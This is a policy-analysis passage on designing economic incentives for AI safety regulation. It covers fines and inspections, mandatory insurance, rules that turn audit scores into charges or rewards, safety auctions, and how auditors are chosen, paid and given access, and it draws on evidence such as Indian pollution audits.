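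More inspections don't always improve compliance much. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. Compliance improved only slightly. The extra inspections were random and found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator targeted itself. Using a formal model, the researchers estimated that targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Fixing inspections by law therefore has a drawback, because it limits the regulator's ability to target them. An AI regulator could reduce this problem by guaranteeing every large developer a basic inspection and keeping some inspectors free to follow up on warning signs.

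The available figures on data protection show that regulators rarely impose fines, but they don't measure how companies respond to them. Lin and colleagues cite a finding that only 1.3% of investigations by EU data protection authorities from 2018 to 2023 led to a fine, and note that authorities or courts later reduced many of the fines. If an AI developer faced a 1.3% chance of a sanction, the fine would have to exceed $100 billion to outweigh the $1.3 billion cost of the delay. The chance may be much higher for a serious breach by a famous company, since the investigations also include minor complaints.

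### Restricting models and requiring insurance

The evidence from other industries favours spending more on detection before raising maximum fines that are already large. But a $1 million maximum is too low to deter the biggest developers, even with better detection. To deter a breach, a fine has to exceed the developer's gain divided by the chance of a sanction. With a gain of $1.3 billion and a 30% chance, the fine has to exceed $4.3 billion, or 6.7% of the $65 billion in revenue, which is more than twice the EU's limit.

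An order that restricts a model can cost a developer more than the largest fine allowed by law. If the restricted model brings in a fifth of the developer's revenue, or $250 million a week, an order lasting just over 17 weeks would cost the developer the same $4.3 billion. If the regulator blocks the model's release until the developer has done the missing safety work, the developer gains nothing by skipping that work. Such an order also works on a start-up that has no money to pay a fine.

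*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which the sanction is a loss of speed. Developers that follow safety precautions can slow down a rival that ignores them, but doing so also slows them down. If ignoring safety makes development 1.5 times as fast, unsafe developers tend to win out, against the common interest, when their risk of losing everything in a disaster is between 33% and 78%. When the prize is large, a sanction strong enough to halt unsafe developers favours safe behaviour throughout this range.

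In Han and colleagues' model, fast, unsafe development is better for society when the risk of disaster is below 33%, so slowing it down is overregulation. Rewarding safe developers with extra speed avoids this problem in several of the cases they studied. But a disaster in the model harms only the developer that took the risk. If it also harmed the public, sanctions would be worthwhile at lower levels of risk.

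Withdrawing a model also takes it away from the hospitals, schools and businesses that rely on it, so a regulator may hesitate to do it, and developers may come to expect this hesitation. Limiting new customers or the most dangerous functions would do less damage, so a regulator might be more willing to do that.

Required insurance deals more directly with companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. If the developer in the earlier example had to buy $20 billion of cover, a 1% risk would add about $200 million a year to its premium. Halving the risk would save it $100 million a year, so the $30 million of safety work would be worthwhile. This works only if the insurer can see the improvement and lower the premium. A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy such insurance voluntarily, because the premiums would cover losses that otherwise fall on other people.

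Trout reports strong evidence from environmental accidents that companies with limited assets take less care, and some evidence that requiring insurance improves outcomes. A government could instead require companies to hold a minimum level of assets. In theory, an asset requirement may work better when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, while an insurance requirement may work better when the company mainly controls how bad the accident would be.

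Insurance can also make a company more careless, because the insurer pays for the damage. Insurers in other industries have sometimes underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information. Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophic risks, preferably through one specialised insurer owned by the developers it covers. The proposal would prevent a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, which is a reason for some caution about the proposal, though the company did not fund the research.

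Setting the premium would be the hardest part, because nobody has good data on how often frontier models cause catastrophes. An insurer that misjudged the risk could reward the wrong precautions. Insurance also pays only up to a limit, so in the example the developer would still have no financial reason to prevent the $80 billion of harm above its cover.

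## Turning an audit result into money

A regulator can attach money to an audit score in four main ways. A pass mark imposes the same charge, or a ban, on every developer below a set score. Graded bands lower the charge at each higher grade. A continuous charge changes a little with every point. A rank reward goes to the developer with the best score, even if that score is low.

### Four rules and three firms

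Suppose three firms would score 30, 50 and 70 out of 100 if no money depended on the score. Raising a score by x points costs a firm x²/20 million dollars, so 10 points cost $5 million and 30 points cost $45 million. The table shows the score each firm would choose if it could predict its score exactly and raise it only by becoming safer.

| Rule | Firm at 30 | Firm at 50 | Firm at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
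| Charge of 24 below a pass mark of 60 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| Bands starting at 40, 60 and 80, each lowering the charge by 8 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Charge of 0.4 for each point below 100 | 34 | 54 | 74 |
| Prize of 24 for the highest score | 30 | 50 | 72 |

With a pass mark, the middle firm spends 5 to avoid a charge of 24, then stops. The strongest firm has already passed, so it does nothing. The weakest firm would have to spend 45 to avoid the same charge, so it pays the 24 and leaves its system as it is. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* for a regulator that bans every model below a threshold. Each firm spends exactly enough to meet the threshold, or submits nothing if selling the model is worth less than that amount.

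Schools show a similar pattern. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) studied Chicago reforms that judged schools by how many pupils reached a set standard. Test scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest.

Bands give more firms a target within reach, but this example makes them look better than they usually would because each firm starts 10 points below the next band. A firm starting at 62 would have to spend 16.2 to reach the next band and save 8, so it would do nothing. If firms' starting scores were spread evenly, bands and the continuous charge would both raise the average score by 4 points. But bands would cost firms about twice as much (1.7 on average instead of 0.8), because some firms would make large, expensive improvements while others did nothing.

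The US tax on cars with high fuel consumption rises in steps as fuel economy falls. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car Notches*, found that carmakers adjusted their cars' fuel economy ratings to just qualify for a lower tax.

The continuous charge gives all three firms the same marginal incentive, because each added point saves 0.4. Each firm adds 4 points, since a fifth point would cost more than it saves. If the charge instead rose by 0.4 with each point, each firm would let its score fall by 4 points.

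The prize has little effect in this example because the firms are far apart. The strongest firm only has to reach 72 to be safe from the middle one, which would need to spend more than 24 to catch up. Two firms that both started at 70 would compete much harder, each willing to add nearly 22 points to win.

### Errors near the pass mark

Real scores contain errors because an auditor tests only a sample of what a model does. Near a pass mark, one more point of true safety is worth the charge multiplied by how much that point raises the chance of passing. In the example, if errors follow a bell curve, an extra point at the pass mark is worth about 1.9 when the standard deviation is 5 points, but only about 0.5 when it is 20 points.

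Small audit errors can increase effort. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5, the middle firm would aim for about 64 instead of 60 to leave itself a margin. The strongest firm would add about one point for the same reason, and the weakest would still give up.

If the audit error had a standard deviation of 20, the middle firm would aim for only 55. It would have a 31% chance of passing even if it did nothing, and more effort would raise that chance slowly. The strongest firm would aim for 74, because it could now fail through bad luck. A pass mark with a very noisy audit therefore works like a weak continuous charge. Under an actual continuous charge, errors that average zero don't change the expected bill, so each firm would still add its 4 points.

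A firm just below the pass mark may also apply again instead of improving. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) simulated a company that applies for a certificate 24 times. Some of its systems fail exactly as often as the limit, and a system must fail less often than that to qualify. When the company faced the same test each time, at least one of these systems got a certificate in 23% of the simulated runs. Tightening the test after every application reduced this to 1%, but it also reduced the share of acceptable systems that got certificates from 94% to 21%.

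### An auction for the safer model

Bornstein and colleagues propose combining a pass mark with a rank reward, so that firms have a reason to go beyond the minimum. Their scheme has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a safety threshold, a deadline and a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval.
2. Each firm decides whether to enter and how much to spend on making its model safer. It can't get this money back if it loses.
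3. The regulator tests the models and bans those below the threshold from release.
4. The regulator pairs the remaining models at random. Both firms in a pair may release their models, but only the one with the safer model gets the premium.

A firm that enters has to decide how far above the threshold to go. Let p be the cost of reaching the threshold, d the value of releasing the model and v the value of the premium to this firm. Suppose that firms which value the premium more also spend more, and write β(x) for what a firm that values it at x would spend. If F(x) is the share of rivals that value the premium at less than x, a firm that spends β(x) wins with probability F(x). Its expected profit is

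d + v·F(x) − β(x)

In equilibrium, the firm can't gain by spending like a firm that values the premium slightly more or slightly less. The derivative must therefore be zero at x = v, which gives β′(v) = v·f(v), where f is the derivative of F. A firm that doesn't care about the premium spends only p. Adding up the increases from 0 to v gives

β(v) = p + ∫₀ᵛ z·f(z) dz

Bornstein and colleagues measure all values on a scale from 0 to 1. In their uniform case, each rival's total value (release plus premium) is equally likely to be anywhere between p and 1, and the premium's share of it is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a half. If p is 0.5, then f(z) is 2·ln(0.5)/(0.5 − 1), or about 2.77, for premiums worth up to 0.25. A firm that values the premium at 0.2 therefore spends

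0.5 + 2.77 × 0.2²/2 ≈ 0.555

The firm wins the auction about 55% of the time, so it earns 0.111 from the premium on average for an extra 0.055 of spending. The auction can also attract firms that a plain threshold would keep out. If releasing the model is worth only 0.46 to this firm, it would lose 0.04 by meeting a plain threshold, but it would expect to gain about 0.015 from the auction.

### How much the auction improves

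Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with a plain threshold. They calculated these gains from their formulas, and no company or regulator has tried the scheme. They also ran 100,000 simulated contests to check that a firm does worse if it spends more or less than the amount the formula gives.

The gains also vary with the threshold. With uniform values and a threshold cost of 0.5, the formulas give average spending about 12% above the threshold. The share of firms that enter rises from about 31% to 39%.

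The uniform case wrongly counts every firm with a total value above 0.5 as a rival. About a fifth of these firms would lose money by entering, such as one whose total value of 0.6 includes a premium worth 0.2. Leaving them out lowers the spending in the worked example only from 0.555 to about 0.552.

The assumptions about testing matter much more. The scheme needs one score that ranks models correctly, and the regulator has to choose how much each kind of harm counts towards it. A good average can also hide a high failure rate in a small group of users. In deVadoss's calculations, an audit of 400 cases has an 85% chance of approving a system whose failure rate for 1% of its users is three times the limit. Checking that group properly would take about 31,200 cases if the auditor sampled users in proportion to their numbers.

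Spending is also the measure of safety in the auction, so the firm that spends more always has the safer model. In reality, one developer may achieve more with less money. To support the link between cost and safety, Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with a growing share of minority faces. As the share rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates fell from about 22.6 to 9.4. This is reasonable evidence that better data can make a classifier fairer, but it is of little use for estimating the cost of preventing a frontier model from helping with a cyberattack.

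Firms and the regulator also draw their test data from the same source, so each firm can know its score before it submits. If the regulator kept its tests secret to make them harder to train for, some of the uncertainty described above would return.

Finally, firms have to want the premium. Bornstein and colleagues give a $10,000 tax credit as an example of a premium, and $3 billion as an example of what releasing a new model might be worth to Google. The credit would have no noticeable effect on Google. Early approval could be worth far more, but only where developers need approval to release a model. None of the state laws in California, New York and Illinois requires such approval.

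Random pairing can also be unfair, since the two safest models might face each other. The regulator could repeat the draw many times and pay each firm according to its share of wins, or pay by overall rank, with the median firm receiving half the premium. Either method makes the reward depend less on luck. But with only five or six large developers, firms may know enough about one another to predict who will win, and a developer that expects to lose has little reason to exceed the threshold.

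### The scores that already exist

The best-known score for AI companies is probably the AI Safety Index, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Expert reviewers grade each company in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance (*Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). They use public material and information from the companies. Only five of the eight companies answered the survey for the December 2025 edition (Fortune, 2025), so a grade may partly reflect how willing a company is to share information.

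In the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, Anthropic came first among nine companies with 2.66 points, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (eWeek, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026). Anthropic received a C+, the other two received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. A charge based on letter grades would therefore treat OpenAI and Google DeepMind alike, while one based on points would not.

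Rankings can change quickly. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) ranked Meta fourth, up from sixth, and xAI seventh, down from fourth. A ranking also can't show whether the whole industry is getting better or worse. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. These are the four highest-ranked companies, so a reward based on rank would still have paid one or more of them.

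AILuminate, a test from the industry and research association MLCommons, grades chatbots instead of companies. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version. The test sends a chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and weapons capable of mass harm. Specialised AI models judge the answers, and people check a small share of the judgements. The chatbot gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each category.

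Developers can practise on some of the prompts, while others stay hidden. This is a sensible compromise between letting developers prepare and stopping them from memorising the test. Version 1.0 judges only single replies, not long conversations, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that a good grade can't guarantee safety.

A third score covers developers' published safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

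If a regulator set a pass mark of 50% on this scale, every company would fail, and those scoring near 8% might not try to pass. Bands starting at 20% would give more of them a realistic target. But the score covers what companies have written down, so a company could raise its score by promising more without changing what it does. The gap between the median and the best practice was largest for governance (20% against 75%), where a company can borrow established methods from other industries.

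None of the EU or US state laws covered earlier ties money to these scores. Customers and investors could still use the scores to choose between companies, though little public evidence shows how much business a developer gains or loses this way.

### Whether publishing a grade is enough

The best-known evidence on public grades comes from restaurants. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

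Later evidence weakened the health result. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used more hospital data and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began. Admissions then fell as the outbreak faded, including in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. The grades may still have led restaurants to clean more, but the fall in illness is weak evidence that they did. A rise in AI safety scores would need a similar check against actual incidents.

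In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) is more optimistic about public recognition and proposes a presidential medal and a public ranking for AI safety. He cites a US programme that recognises workplaces for good safety management. Its members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, but this doesn't show how much the recognition helped, because safer workplaces are more likely to join.

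Arbel also proposes financial rewards for safety certification. Customers might get a tax credit of, say, 10% when they buy certified AI services, and the government could favour certified developers in its own purchases. If a developer sold $10 billion of services a year, the credit would be worth up to $1 billion to its customers. That is far more than any fine under the state laws, but the whole credit depends on whether the developer reaches a single pass mark. Arbel acknowledges that many safety tests mostly track how capable a model is. A certificate based on such tests could reward developers for capability work they would have done anyway.

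### Rules that keep unsafe developers out

A regulator could instead design the charges so that unsafe developers choose not to enter the market. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule under which a developer pays an entry fee and receives a licence that limits its income according to its test results. Safe developers, but not unsafe ones, should expect to earn back more than the fee.

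In the simplest version, the licence is worth R if the system passes a test and nothing if it fails. If the test wrongly passes an unsafe system with probability α (alpha), the entry fee C has to be at least

α·R

Suppose a licence is worth $20 million and the test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe systems. With a $1 million fee, a developer with an unsafe system can't expect to make a profit, while one with a safe system and an 80% chance of passing expects to make $15 million after the fee. The fee puts the burden of proof on developers, which usually know more about their systems than the regulator does.

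The fee becomes very large when a product is valuable. For a model that will earn $10 billion, a test that wrongly passes 5% of unsafe systems needs a fee of $500 million. A $10 million fee would be enough only if the test wrongly passed no more than one unsafe system in a thousand. A start-up with a safe model might be unable to raise the money for a large fee.

Singh and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind can separate safe from unsafe developers perfectly only if the set of unsafe results includes its boundary and every random mixture of unsafe systems also counts as unsafe. A checklist can violate the second condition. Suppose a medical model must be more than 70% accurate for both men and women. One model scores 90% for men and 60% for women, and another scores 60% and 90%, so both fail. But a company that sends each patient to one of them at random gets 75% for both groups and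 passes, without improving either model.

The regulator could close this gap by treating such mixtures as unsafe, but it would then have to reject an ordinary model that scores 75% for both groups. It could judge average accuracy instead, which satisfies the condition but lets a good result for men make up for a bad one for women. None of these choices is clearly best, and the mixture may be acceptable if the regulator cares only about each group's results.

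In one experiment, Singh and colleagues compared two models that identify birds in photographs. One relied heavily on the background, such as water behind a waterbird, and the other relied on it less. With an entry fee of 15 and a maximum income of 250, the licence of the model that relied less on the background rose to the maximum, while the other's never covered the fee. The experiment shows that the calculation works on a standard dataset, but it didn't involve real companies deciding whether to enter a market.

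### Charging for false declarations

An auditor often needs the developer to explain how customers use its system. A developer could make the system look safer by claiming that customers mostly use it for easy tasks. deVadoss proposes comparing the developer's claim with actual use and charging a penalty for the difference. The penalty is calculated with a scoring rule, a formula that gives an honest forecast the lowest expected penalty.

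Suppose that half of a chatbot's conversations are about medicine and half are casual, but its developer declares 20% and 80%. Both shares are wrong by 0.3, so the lie adds

λ × (0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.18λ

to the expected penalty, where λ (lambda) sets how severe the penalty is. If λ is ten times the value of the certificate, the lie costs 1.8 times what the certificate is worth. Moving each share by only one percentage point would cost 0.2% of the certificate's value. Small lies are therefore nearly free, and deVadoss proves that in most cases no finite penalty removes the temptation completely.

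The penalty can still make the remaining lies fairly harmless. deVadoss simulated 500 AI systems, 421 of which failed too often to deserve a certificate. Without a penalty, developers that described their use as favourably as possible got certificates for these systems about 46% of the time. With λ at ten times the certificate's value, this fell to 0.21%, almost the same as when developers described their use honestly.

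The formula charges even honest developers. In the chatbot example, a truthful declaration would still cost five times the value of the certificate, because a forecast of shares cannot predict each individual conversation. The regulator could calculate this amount from actual use and refund it without changing the incentive to be honest. But it would need reliable records of that use, for example from cloud companies or app stores, and if a developer runs its models on its own computers, it may be the only one that has them.

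## Choosing and paying the auditor

Tying money to an audit score encourages safety work only if the score reflects that work. Suppose a developer owes $10 million if it fails an audit. A careful auditor passes 90% of developers that have done the required safety work and 20% of those that haven't. Doing the work raises the chance of passing by 70 percentage points, which saves the developer $7 million on average. A lenient auditor passes 95% of developers that have done the work and 85% of those that haven't, so the same work saves only $1 million on average. If the work costs $3 million, the developer comes out ahead by doing it only when the auditor is careful.

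Accuracy can also cost the auditor money. Suppose that failing a client loses the auditor next year's contract, worth $1 million in profit. If a regulator re-checks one report in five, the penalty for a false pass it catches has to exceed $5 million to make honest reporting more profitable. If the client couldn't replace the auditor, the auditor wouldn't lose any profit by reporting honestly, and a much smaller penalty would be enough.

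### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have needed a yearly audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. The formal safeguards were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants and could ban auditors that filed false reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

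But the plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They studied 473 plants and randomly chose about half for four changes:

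- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor 45,000 rupees whatever it found.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

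Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, with 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges measured the same pollution, 59% of their readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

The new system cut this figure to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better auditors. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

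Plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

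Honest audits led only the dirtiest plants to cut their pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely imposed serious penalties for smaller violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

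The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants in the new system, which suggests that the pay made auditors more honest. This comparison over time is weaker evidence than the randomised one. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher pay and still file a false report. Auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if they were re-checked but weren't assigned to plants.

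The new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaning up. Duflo and colleagues estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant but describe these figures as tentative.

Pollution is much easier to re-check than AI safety. Two teams with the same equipment should measure roughly the same amount of soot, but competent teams may honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is. A regulator could have a second team repeat some of the auditor's tests on the same version of the model, which would expose invented results but not badly chosen tests.

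### Why a flat payment isn't enough

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies auditors' pay in a formal model of AI development. Every AI company in the model has to use a private regulator, which checks the company's safety work and can slow the company down. The regulator first chooses to be careful or careless. Companies see this choice and then develop their systems safely or unsafely. Some companies, called conditional, are safe only when their regulator is careful.

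In the main example, careful checking costs the regulator 1 and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. Careless checking costs nothing extra and catches nobody. The government has 1.2 to spend on the regulator for each company, and can pay it in three ways:

- A flat payment goes to every regulator.
- A bounty goes only to regulators that catch an unsafe company.
- A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator misses an unsafe company.

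The table shows what a regulator earns after costs, with the careful regulator's earnings first.

| Companies' behaviour | Flat payment (careful / careless) | Bounty (careful / careless) | Vigilant payment (careful / careless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −0.28 / 0 | −0.57 / 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |

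With a flat payment, a careless regulator always earns 1 more than a careful one, so the payment doesn't improve the checks. The first year in Gujarat doesn't contradict this, because flat pay there came with re-checks and auditors could expect to lose future work if they filed false reports.

The bounty fails because conditional companies behave safely under a careful regulator, which then catches nobody, earns no bounty and can't recover its costs. Bova and colleagues add that a bounty could tempt regulators to invent or exaggerate violations.

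The vigilant payment makes careful checking worthwhile when companies are conditional. It has to be larger than

(extra cost of careful checking) / (1 − q²)

where q is the chance that a careless regulator catches an unsafe company. With q at 0, the payment has to exceed 1. If careless checking caught half of unsafe companies, it would have to exceed 1.33, because careless regulators would keep the money more often.

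Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tended to copy whoever was doing better. Unsafe companies developed 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but had a 60% risk of disaster. The prize for finishing first was worth 100 per period of safe development, while safety cost 1. With bounties, regulators ended up careless and companies unsafe. With vigilant payments, careful regulators and conditional companies became much more common. But companies sometimes drifted into always being safe, which made regulators careless, and unsafe development returned.

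The calculation assumes that the government eventually discovers every unsafe company the regulator missed. If the government discovered only a quarter of them, a careless regulator would usually keep its payment, and the payment would have to exceed 4 instead of 1 to make careful checking worthwhile. The government therefore needs its own way, such as incident reports or repeat tests, to find problems the regulator missed.

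### Slowing down low-risk developers

A careful regulator can also slow down companies whose work was not very risky. In the main example, a company caught working unsafely has to work at half the speed of a safe one. A project that takes a safe company 12 months would take an unsafe company 8 months, or 24 if it worked at the reduced speed throughout.

Bova and colleagues extend a race model by Han, Pereira and colleagues. In both models, slowing a company that develops unsafely is harmful overall if the risk of disaster is below 33%. Bova and colleagues find that a detection rate of about 60% best matches companies' choices to what is good for society. A much higher rate would also deter risks that are worth taking in the model. A larger payment to regulators deters more unsafe development but leads to more checks on low-risk companies.

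Bova and colleagues also compare this system with a government agency that always checks carefully. The agency removes all unsafe development in the range where it is harmful, but it slows down many more low-risk companies. Private regulators slow down fewer of these companies because they stop investing in careful checks when those checks don't change companies' behaviour.

These results depend heavily on whose losses are counted. The basic model, like the one it extends, leaves out harm to the public. If skipping safety made development four times as fast, skipping it would be the better choice under the model at any risk below 75%. That is hard to accept if the disaster could kill members of the public. When Bova and colleagues add harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefits of getting AI sooner, private regulation improves welfare in many more cases. Once outside harm is large enough,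 slowing down some low-risk developers is no longer an important concern.

### The case for private verification bodies

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes licensing private regulators to oversee AI companies. The government would set required outcomes, such as a maximum rate at which a bank's AI system may approve fraudulent transactions. Companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, and the government would audit the regulators against those outcomes.

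Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures can't turn broad goals into technical rules fast enough. Industry standards bodies have more expertise, but they make value judgements that democratic governments should make. Under their proposal, elected officials would choose the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to find better ways of checking that they are met. For example, a private regulator could build software that continually samples a bank's transactions. It could also work in several countries by getting a licence in each. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be subject to such a system, although the idea isn't limited to companies like it.

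The independent verification organizations in recent bills are a version of this idea. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to use licensed ones.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own auditors, so a strict auditor might lose customers to a lenient one. The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a developer's risk loses its own money.

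Evidence from credit ratings supports the objection. Rating agencies often earn their fees from the companies whose debt they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. In 2008, New York's attorney general persuaded agencies to collect their fees upfront. This made it harder for a company to withhold payment over a bad rating, but the company could still choose a different agency next time.

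Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for verification organizations, points out in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the company building the system, the organization testing it and the government setting the standard would all be separate. That prevents developers from writing their own tests, but it doesn't remove the pressure to please a paying client. Gujarat's auditors faced that pressure even though they were separate from both the plants and the regulator.

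Another reply is that the government can withdraw an auditor's licence. California's SB 813 will require designated verification organizations to stay independent of the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. A rule like this could stop an auditor from owning shares in a client but still leave it dependent on the client's next contract. Gujarat's regulator could also withdraw auditors' certificates, but auditors there still filed false reports. The threat of losing a licence is a much stronger incentive if somebody regularly re-checks the auditor's work.

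Some supporters also want these organizations to test products instead of reviewing paperwork. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compares verification to a crash test rather than a check on whether a developer kept its promises. Direct tests would make a false pass easier to prove, because another team could repeat them. But a developer could still look for the tester with the easiest test.

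Insurers lack data on AI catastrophes. They have also begun to exclude AI risks from their policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the think tank CSIS. CSIS recommends licensing verification organizations and preparing government cover for catastrophic losses. A Fortune article (2026) supporting the FRONTIER Act similarly argues that insurers need trusted outside assessments before they can cover catastrophic AI risks.

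Insurance and verification could work together if the insurer hired the auditor, because the auditor's client would then be a company that loses money when an audit wrongly passes a developer. Developers might still shop for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would have to pay for its mistakes, at least up to the policy limit.

The objection is mainly about who chooses the auditor, and a licensing system could take that choice away from developers. Developers could pay fixed fees into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors and pay them from it. Random assignment would remove some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark are counting on, because auditors would no longer need to attract customers. The public body could restore some of it by giving more work to auditors whose findings are most often confirmed in re-checks.

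### Access and publication

An honest auditor still needs enough information to find problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The first and lowest level matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. The second requires more confidential information and covers the company as a whole, including how it uses models internally. The paper recommends the first level for leading AI systems generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

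At the highest level, the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the developer. Neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, so even an auditor with perfect incentives could miss something the developer hid.

Anthropic's proposed rules for advanced AI also call for outside evaluators. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the proposal in its July 2026 analysis of SB 813. The analysis also describes the June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the predecessor of the FRONTIER Act. The table compares the three proposals.

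| Proposal | Choice and payment of the auditor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Standard contract terms to prevent shopping for a favourable auditor; disclosure of financial ties; urgent work on other ways to pay | Model internals, training, use of computing power, governance records and staff interviews, depending on the audit | Summary or redacted report for outsiders; full report for the board, executives and sometimes regulators |
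| Anthropic's proposed rules | No financial interest in the developer; government or pooled funding as an option | Unredacted risk report, the most capable models and reasonable answers to relevant questions | Evaluator's own review, including disagreements and whether redactions were appropriate |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act draft | Developer hires a licensed auditor twice a year; a federal centre sets conflict-of-interest rules | Unredacted materials, staff and records | Results go to the federal centre, which publishes combined findings |

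The proposals differ in what they would make public, which could matter a lot. Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator couldn't reveal confidential information but could publicly criticise the developer's risk report or its behaviour during the review. The federal draft would give enforcers the details, but customers would see only combined findings, which might not show how individual developers compare.

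According to Brundage and colleagues, developers now have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. A developer that controls publication can mislead the public even if every auditor is honest. If each audit has a 30% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, a developer that commissions three independent audits of that model has about a 66% chance of getting at least one pass. It could then publish the pass and keep the other results private. Requiring developers to register each audit before it starts and disclose its result would prevent this.

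An auditor can also become too close to a company. But an embedded assessor, who works inside a developer for an extended period, may see safety decisions as staff make them. This should make it harder for the developer to put on a good show for a single visit. Embedding an assessor also fits Brundage and colleagues' recommendation to combine occasional deep reviews with continuous monitoring, because a change to a model can make an audit out of date within days.

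An assessor who shares an office with developers may start to see problems as the developers do. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Rotating assessors frequently would reduce this problem but waste much of what each had learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may work better for complex businesses.

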